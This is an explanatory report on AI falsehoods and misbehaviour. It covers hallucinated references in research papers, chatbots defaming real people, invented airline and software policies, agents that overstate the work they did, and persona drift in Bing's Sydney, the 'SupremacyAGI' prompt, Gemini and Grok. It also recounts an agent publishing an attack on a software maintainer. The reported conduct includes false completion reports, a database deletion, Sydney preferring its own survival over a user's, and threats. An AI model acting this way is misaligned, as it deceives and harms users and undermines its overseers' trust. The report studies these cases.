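The invented references were also spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Most authors involved seem to have accepted a few bad suggestions among good ones. They tended to have published less than others in their field and to work alone or in small teams. The real researchers named in invented references were disproportionately people who were already prominent.

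Screening stopped few invented references. arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references. In a sample of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the suspected fake references remained in the published version.

### Counting by hand at conferences

A smaller collection allows people to check every suspicious reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They extracted about 742,000 references and kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, whose papers are easy to look up. A program then compared each title with those in the databases:

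similarity = 1 − d / length of the longer title

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. The program flagged a reference if every title scored below 0.9, so an 80-character title could contain eight wrong characters and still pass.

This flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping if they found a fake. They found fakes in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a fake, compared with 61% of those with four.

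The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share reached 3.7%. The method did not change between the years, so extraction errors alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise in the share. Sakai and colleagues advise against punishing authors for a fake reference alone, because they may have copied it in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. The organisers of ACL 2026 were stricter. In a statement on rejecting such papers, they said that final checks had found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers, as Badalova and Mayr note.

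A similar rise appears in research on computing education, though the numbers are small. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Here too, most suspected cases were false alarms. A manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 across all the conferences and journals in the study.

### How 17% became 0.14%

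Skipping that manual check can make a study's results badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how this figure related to the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data. The corrected version, İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, puts the fabrication rate at about 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

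The first program read references from PDF files, where the space between two items often disappears. When a DOI ran into the web address after it, the program looked up both as one identifier, found no match, and recorded the reference as hallucinated. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references.

İlter traced all 939 supposed phantoms back to the papers' original source files and found that none was a fabrication. Of these, 208 matched no reference in the files, and 652 were real works that a better program confirmed automatically. The first program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 actual fakes.

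The corrected figure covers only one narrow kind of paper, 11 of the 13 fakes come from two papers, and no second person independently checked İlter's verdicts. But other audits could easily repeat the error in the first version, since many of them read PDFs. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid it by subtracting the error rate from before ChatGPT, which removes extraction errors as long as their rate stays constant. The *Lancet* and ACL teams had people check what their programs found.

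### What automatic checkers catch and miss

Authors and editors can now run similar programs on a single paper. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, such as invented works, wrong authors or faulty DOIs.

| Checker | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
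|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best of them, RefChecker, missed almost none of the faulty references but also flagged half of the correct ones. Nearly half of its warnings were still right, because almost a third of the references in the test had problems. False references are much rarer in an ordinary paper. If 14 of 10,000 references were invented, as in İlter's corrected study, and RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 14 fakes and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The test was small, and some of those alarms would point to real mistakes in a reference, but an editor could hardly accuse anyone based on a single warning.

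A program can raise a false alarm when it misreads a PDF or when a real work, such as a thesis or a workshop paper, is missing from the databases. It can also miss recombined references. In İlter's sample, two fakes had the correct arXiv number of a real paper but a changed title and some or all of the authors invented. A program that only checks whether the number works would approve them. İlter's automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine recombined references, in part because the altered titles no longer led to the real work.

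Invented references are also getting into the databases used to check citations. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can acquire an entry once someone has cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in such entries that match no real publication. A checker that accepts these entries as proof that a work exists will approve the next paper that cites the same invented work.

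Misused works pass all of these checks. Zhao and colleagues consider them more common than invented titles. Researchers are still developing reliable ways to detect them.

### The Deloitte report

Official reports often have no opponent or peer reviewers to check their references. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It cited a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the same university, noticed the reference. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

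Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the press, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. The errors included references to nonexistent reports and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure service. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, for almost three months readers could not use some of the references to check the basis for the findings.

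## False statements about people, company rules and the system's own work

A reader can catch most invented references by searching for the title. Many other false statements by chatbots come with no source to look up. To check a chatbot's claim that a named man abused children, or that an airline refunds part of a fare, the reader would have to search court records or ask the airline. Someone harmed by a false statement may never have used the chatbot, and so may not know about it.

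### Crimes attributed to real people

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would describe his articles. It falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowed people. Bernklau had spent years reporting on trials for such crimes. Copilot also gave his address and phone number and, when asked, directions to his home, according to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*.

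In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), computing lecturer Simon Thorne offers a likely explanation for why a model might describe a court reporter as the defendant. A court report puts the reporter's name close to a description of the crime. If the training text contains many such reports, the name makes words about crime more probable, and the model may attribute the crime to the reporter. This can happen even if every article is accurate. heise points out that lawyers and judges run the same risk.

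Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person counted as the author. A Bavarian data protection official then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared from Copilot's answers, but they were back a few days later.

A false claim about Bernklau is harder to remove from a language model than from a search engine, which can delete a link to a false page. The model's association is spread across its internal numbers, with no single entry to delete. Its answers also vary randomly, so a few harmless ones don't prove that the problem is gone. Developers can block answers about a person, but OpenAI has said that such a filter would affect all information about that person, true or false. Microsoft eventually gave Copilot a fixed reply to questions about the case, which explained the error and said that Bernklau was innocent. This fix helps only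 Bernklau, whose case had made the news. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that his own attempt at legal action initially failed.

Courts disagree about how far a warning protects the company. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that a gun-rights group had accused him of fraud and embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have believed the statement. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

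In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The overviews had linked two publishers to subscription scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law had long held search engines liable only after someone notified them of a clear violation. The court treated AI Overviews differently because they contain new statements, some of which appear in none of the pages they cite. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves. Under the interim injunction, Google could be fined up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google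 planned to appeal.

In a third case, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually abused a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that the statements are true. As a public figure, Starbuck must prove that the people responsible at Google knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 appeared. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage Starbuck only had to show that his claim could possibly succeed.

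### Invented company rules

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

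In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

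Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the ruling did not depend on what caused the wrong answer. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the answer may have come from a badly written script, though people often cite the case as an example of hallucination.

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor began logging customers out when they switched between computers. Customers who wrote to the company got a reply from "Sam", an AI support agent that clearly used a language model, saying that a subscription now covered only one device. There was no such rule. A co-founder, Michael Truell, corrected the answer on Reddit, but some customers had already announced that they were cancelling. Unlike Moffatt, who could have found the real policy by following a link, Cursor's customers had nothing comparable to check, and the invented rule seemed to explain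 the logouts they had experienced.

### False credentials and harmful advice

In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that chatbots built by users of Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers when asked for proof. If the context describes the speaker as a therapist, "yes" is a probable answer to "Are you licensed?", and a number in the right format is a probable response to a request for proof. People can check a licence number against a public register, but someone seeking help in a crisis may not think to do so.

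The harm from wrong advice depends on what the user does next. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. To win, he will presumably have to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and a record of the conversation may not be enough to prove that.

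### False reports of finished work

Language models also make false statements about their own actions. In 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to run it.

An agent with tools has a record of its actions in its context, so it could report its work correctly. But reviews often end with a sentence such as "I checked all 40 files", and the agent may be likely to write that even when the record shows it checked only 25.

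Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overstate their work. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each task 20 times per model. They planted between one and four defects in each set of files. The files fitted into every model's context, and the instructions did not pressure the agent to hide anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

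A program then searched the record of each run for the contents of every file. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it, so an agent could pass without reading most of the text. Another model compared the agent's report with the program's results.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
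| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and four fifths of the reports on those runs were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review gave users no such warning, although they had missed more than half of the defects.

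In another experiment with six of the models, the researchers required the agent to delegate parts of the work to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading.

These percentages do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues built large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for that model. The study is better evidence that different models make false reports without being told to deceive.

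Training may encourage false claims about completed work. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident claim that the work is complete can earn a better rating than an honest admission that it isn't, much as right-or-wrong grading favours a guess over "I don't know". OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the three later GPT-5.6 models in the study gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether grading was the cause.

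Users run into the same problem in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. This figure excludes false reports that the developer believed. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share involving false reports grew.

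An agent can also give a false report when its result is good. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completion from all five models it tested, even in runs that passed in full. Confirmed cases ranged from 17 for Anthropic's Opus to 55 for its Sonnet. In about half of Sonnet's cases, the evaluators found no concrete defect in the work. Typically, the agent had said that all checks passed when its own figures were below the required level.

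### Apologies and confessions

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) notes that people who supervise agents increasingly rely on the agents' own accounts to investigate failures. After Replit's agent deleted a founder's database, it wrote "I deleted the entire database without permission" (quoted by Wang and colleagues). The missing data confirmed this, but the agent also wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. Similarly, ChatGPT has promised a user that it would report their conversation to OpenAI, which it had no way to do.

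An agent's explanation of why it did something is even harder to trust. Its log shows which command it ran, but not the calculations that made that command more probable than another. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but research cited by Smyth and colleagues has found that this text can leave out what drove the answer. When an angry user demands an explanation, the model is likely to apologize and give a plausible motive, whether or not that motive had anything to do with the error.

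Models sometimes confess to false statements that a check cannot confirm. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) asked an agent after each interaction whether it had said anything it believed at the time to be false, and if so, what. In 2,768 transcripts the agent admitted to a falsehood although an automatic check had flagged none. A second check of the listed statements found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of these confessions (71%), though some may have concerned matters that the available documents could not settle. In the other 795, it found a false statement that the first check had missed, so a confession can be a useful lead if someone checks it.

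Starbuck's lawsuit relies on two such confessions. He alleges that Google's AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck calls the system a habitual source of falsehoods yet wants the court to believe it on these points. Adams let both claims stand for now because it was possible that the system could count its users and examine its own design. The exact figure proves little, since a model can invent a seven-digit number as easily as a docket number for a nonexistent case like *Varghese*. Google's internal records would be much better evidence of how many people received the statements and whether anyone designed the system to make them.

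## Rants, threats and demands that arise during a conversation

A long, emotional or leading conversation can make a chatbot likely to write like a jealous lover or a tyrant, just as an angry question makes it likely to apologize.

### How a conversation changes the persona

Post-training makes the assistant by far the likeliest speaker at the start of a conversation, but the training text contains many other kinds of dialogue. Each message makes some of them a better match for the conversation so far. A simplified calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose the odds of a melodramatic character are 1 to 999 at the start, and each exchange is three times as typical of a dialogue with that character as of one with the assistant:

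odds of the melodramatic character after n exchanges = (1/999) × 3ⁿ

After seven exchanges, the odds that the next reply would be melodramatic are about 2.2 to 1, or about 69%. The chatbot's own strange replies also raise the odds. Real models don't follow such a neat rule, and the experiments described below only partly support it.

*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares chatbots to improv comedians, who accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it.

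### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. In hidden instructions, which McGregor reprints, Microsoft gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and told it to keep that name secret and to make its replies "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging".

On 14 February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. About fifteen messages in, he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people hide. He asked the chatbot to describe its own and to "be as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot called this "just an experiment" and then wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Roose did try to steer it back to ordinary search, as Wang and colleagues describe, but the transcript shows that he did so only in the later part of the conversation.

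When Roose asked what destructive acts this shadow self might enjoy, the chatbot began a list that included hacking, but a safety filter replaced the list with a refusal. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, and got a full list. Later the chatbot asked to change the subject. When Roose pressed on "as a friend", it called him pushy and manipulative. He apologised, and they agreed to be friends.

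After more than forty messages, Roose asked for a secret, "something you've never told anyone". The chatbot replied that it was really Sydney and was in love with him. Roose then tried to move on to other subjects, but he could not get the chatbot to stop talking about love. When he mentioned that he was married, it answered, "You're married, but you're not happy."

Other users met hostility after asking much more ordinary questions. In a conversation that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, someone asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, although it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. Pringle reported in *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (2023) that the chatbot told testers who corrected it about the year to "change their attitude". Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening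 Users Who Provoke It* describes screenshots in which the chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, an engineering student who had published its hidden rules, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside the intended tone. The company believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. It soon limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. After five turns the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It admitted that its internal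 testing would not typically have included such long and intricate sessions.

A limit of five turns would have ended Roose's conversation long before he mentioned a shadow self. Clearing the context also removes any strange replies that could lead to more. But it removes useful information too, and many users asked for longer conversations. Microsoft then raised the limit to six turns, planned further increases, and let users choose a precise, balanced or creative tone.

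A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Microsoft had stopped the outbursts and that other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. He now most often heard people complain that chatbots were boring, but he still thought Microsoft had been right to act.

### Copilot as "SupremacyAGI", February 2024

By February 2024 Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot, and a single message could change its persona. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* printed a prompt that users pasted in, which told the chatbot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and disliked being "legally required to answer your questions and worship you". The prompt had circulated on Reddit for at least a month, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it*.

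Copilot went along with the premise. In one reply, quoted in DailyAI's *Microsoft’s Copilot goes into God mode and it’s a little scary*, it cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024" that made worship compulsory and threatened anyone who refused with "severe consequences". Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature". After a patch, Copilot treated questions about SupremacyAGI as a joke. The limit on conversation length could not have prevented this, because the first message contained the whole premise.

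Fortune (2024) reported other disturbing replies from the same period, including one in which Copilot gave the data scientist Colin Fraser mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft said that users had written a small number of prompts to get around its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters.

### Gemini's outbursts, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about elderly care and elder abuse. The Hindu's *Google’s AI chatbot Gemini verbally abused user, told them to die* describes a long conversation in which Gemini mostly answered normally, then sent a message that began "This is for you, human" and ended "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." The student's sister, who was sitting beside him, told CBS News that they were both "thoroughly freaked out", according to *Google AI chatbot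 responds with a threatening message*. Google said that the reply broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but nobody outside the company knows what caused it. The questions about abuse may have made abusive language more likely, but telling the user to die would still be an unlikely reply to them.

In the summer of 2025, Gemini began insulting itself while trying to fix a bug. A programmer had left it working on a compiler, a program that translates code, inside the code editor Cursor. Its comments were "cautiously optimistic" at first but grew more desperate as its fixes kept failing. It wrote "I am going to have a stroke" and predicted its own "complete and total mental breakdown", according to Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and "all possible and impossible universes",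 and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, PC Gamer reported.

The programmer had walked away, so the only new input came from Gemini's own comments and the failed tests. Repetition like this makes more repetition likely, because a sentence that already appears twenty times in the context is a very likely next sentence. In an earlier case, from June, Gemini was working as an agent, which allowed it to delete files. It called itself a fool that "can no longer be trusted" and then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*.

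Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug". A spokesperson said it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates to reduce it. Gemini is so widely used that just under 1% of its traffic could still include a great many conversations.

### Why it matters who started it

The SupremacyAGI replies show that users could talk Copilot out of its normal persona, but they are weak evidence of what it would write to someone who hadn't pasted in the prompt. Those users expected something strange and mostly wanted a screenshot. Gemini's message to the student is much more worrying, because he had no reason to expect it and could have been alone or suicidal. Even very rare messages of this kind matter in a popular product. A chatbot that gave a billion replies a day, and produced one such message in every hundred million, would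 send ten of them a day.

Roose coaxed the chatbot into describing dark wishes, but he used ordinary language and eventually asked it to stop. A company can too easily dismiss such cases as provocation. A lonely or distressed person may also ask leading questions, press for intimacy or return to the same dark subject for hours without meaning to trick the chatbot.

A published conversation may leave out earlier messages or custom instructions that prompted a hostile reply, particularly when the only evidence is a screenshot. Hostility can also come from an operator's instructions or from training, as with xAI's chatbot Grok and an agent that attacked a software maintainer.

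### Measuring persona drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far conversations pull a model away from its assistant persona. They used three models whose internals anyone can inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of a model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its activations while it answered 240 questions in each role and when it answered as itself.

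The characters differed most along one dimension, which ran from roles such as evaluator and consultant to roles such as bard and ghost. The models' normal persona was close to the evaluator and consultant end. The researchers defined the "assistant axis" as the average activations of the normal persona minus those of the role-played characters. A reply's position on this axis shows how assistant-like the model's internal state was while writing it. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim a human name or birthplace, and pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

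To study how models drift from their assistant persona, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the persona's usual range when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted well outside it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked about the AI's own nature. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it. Roose's questions about a shadow self combined several of these triggers.

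The researchers then tested whether the content of a user's message could predict the model's next position on the axis. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, messages should have predicted the movement better. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on earlier drift, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far.

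In one conversation, Qwen also drifted back toward the assistant. A prompt had made it act as a broker of illegal information, and a series of practical questions then returned it to the assistant's range. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one about half the time.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The further a first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question in the next turn (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The model also gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel at a similar distance.

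To reduce drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations of a layer, v is the direction of the axis (with length one), ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 to a position of 3 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged.

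With this correction, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that used role-play to get around their safety training, and did about as well as before on four tests of ability. The evidence on drift in ordinary conversation is weaker. The researchers replayed a few conversations with the same user messages and found that the corrected models gave safer replies, such as encouraging an isolated user to seek other company. The users were simulated and could not react to the new replies, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

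### Distress after repeated rejection

In the case of the Gemini loops, the programmer had not asked about feelings. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to reproduce such breakdowns by giving models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejecting every answer. They collected 4,000 replies from each of nine models. Another model scored the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high.

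More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a high score, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. The user's message was a neutral rejection each time, so the rise must have come at least partly from the accumulated context, though the test cannot fully separate the effect of the model's own distressed replies from that of repeated failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became harshly self-critical, and in one reply it refused to respond to any more messages containing "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

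Telling Gemma to stay calm helped, but 10.5% of its replies still had high scores. Training it on examples of calm replies did not help. Teaching it to prefer the calm reply in each of 280 pairs of replies to the puzzles, one calm and one distressed, cut the share of high scores from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to subjects other than puzzles, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Measurements of its activations suggested that the training also reduced internal signs of distress, so it probably did more than hide the distress.

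The retrained model still recovered poorly once a breakdown had begun. When the researchers gave it the start of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations scored high, and no model they tested recovered consistently. This is fairly direct evidence that strange text in a conversation makes a model more likely to produce more of it, which is a reason to start a new conversation instead of arguing with a chatbot that has begun to rant.

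Developers have seen milder signs of distress in newer models. Soligo and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which described such signs in specific cases where the model's reasoning was in conflict.

### Imitation or unstable training

Some of these outputs closely resemble fiction. Bing's chatbot wrote about stealing nuclear codes and escaping its makers' control, and McGregor argues that it was continuing a pattern from stories about dangerous AI. Tests of models before post-training support this explanation. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, all sometimes continued distressed text in the same distressed tone, so they must have learned the pattern from their training text. Soligo and colleagues also cite a case in which training data led a model to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misbehaving AI, and later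 research that reduced such effects by filtering the data.

Some models break down much more often than others, and the evidence points to post-training as the reason. Imitation alone doesn't explain the difference, since most developers train on broadly similar text. Soligo and colleagues gave models the first 20 tokens of a reply, before any distress appeared, and let them continue. Gemma's continuations scored high for distress 2% of the time before post-training and 6% after it. The figure for Qwen and OLMo after post-training was 0%. The researchers could not see what in Gemma's post-training had caused the increase, and they could not run the comparison on Gemini.

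Google's explanation for Gemini's behavior, a looping bug, accounts for the repetition but not the choice of words. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also harshly self-critical in the puzzle tests, where it was not stuck in a loop. The post-training of Bing's chatbot may have been unfinished. Roose says the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft (2023) says the company worked with GPT-4 for months before the public release. That timing makes unfinished post-training plausible but doesn't prove it.

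Both influences may have shaped Gemini's answers in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), in which researchers questioned it as a therapist would. Gemini described its training as a traumatic childhood with "Strict Parents" and wrote that it had learned "to fear the loss function", the measure of error that training reduces. No prompt had suggested that it was traumatised or ashamed. A therapist's questions invite a story about childhood, and the training text contains many such stories, but the shame also fits the self-criticism that Soligo and colleagues found in Gemini. They point out that behaviour alone cannot show whether such outputs reflect internal states, role-play or learned patterns of language.

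## Hostile and grandiose behaviour caused by instructions or training

When a chatbot drifts from its normal persona during a conversation, starting a new conversation usually restores it. This doesn't work if the system prompt or the model's weights cause the change, because the altered persona is present from the first message.

### Tay, 2016

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it. In less than 24 hours, users had baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

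Today's chatbots don't normally learn from users in this way, but hostile posts can still affect a reply if the software includes them in the model's context.

### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. In May 2025 it engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and published the prompt, Michigan Public reported.

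Publishing the prompt did not prevent a second episode two months later. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI updated code that runs before Grok produces a reply, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. These made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X even when the posts were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

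The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

Post-training normally makes extremist replies rare, but an instruction to match a thread's tone works against it. As with Tay, hostile users supplied much of the material, though Grok did not have to learn anything permanently from them.

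xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk's own comments suggest otherwise. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he said he had spent hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. Both accounts could be partly right. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, while the model's training determined how readily it followed them.

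### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 an AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software released a few weeks earlier that lets people run agents on their own computers. The change replaced one function with a faster one, and the agent reported that this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

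Shambaugh rejected the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution. He had also set this task aside for beginners, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and attributed his decision to ego and insecurity. It linked to the post under the rejected proposal and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In *Two Hours of War*, a log dated 11 February, Rathbun (2026) called the post a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned.

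The agent was right that Shambaugh had turned down the code because of who submitted it, but its post presented this as a personal grudge. After further discussion, the maintainers decided the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth adding. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post.

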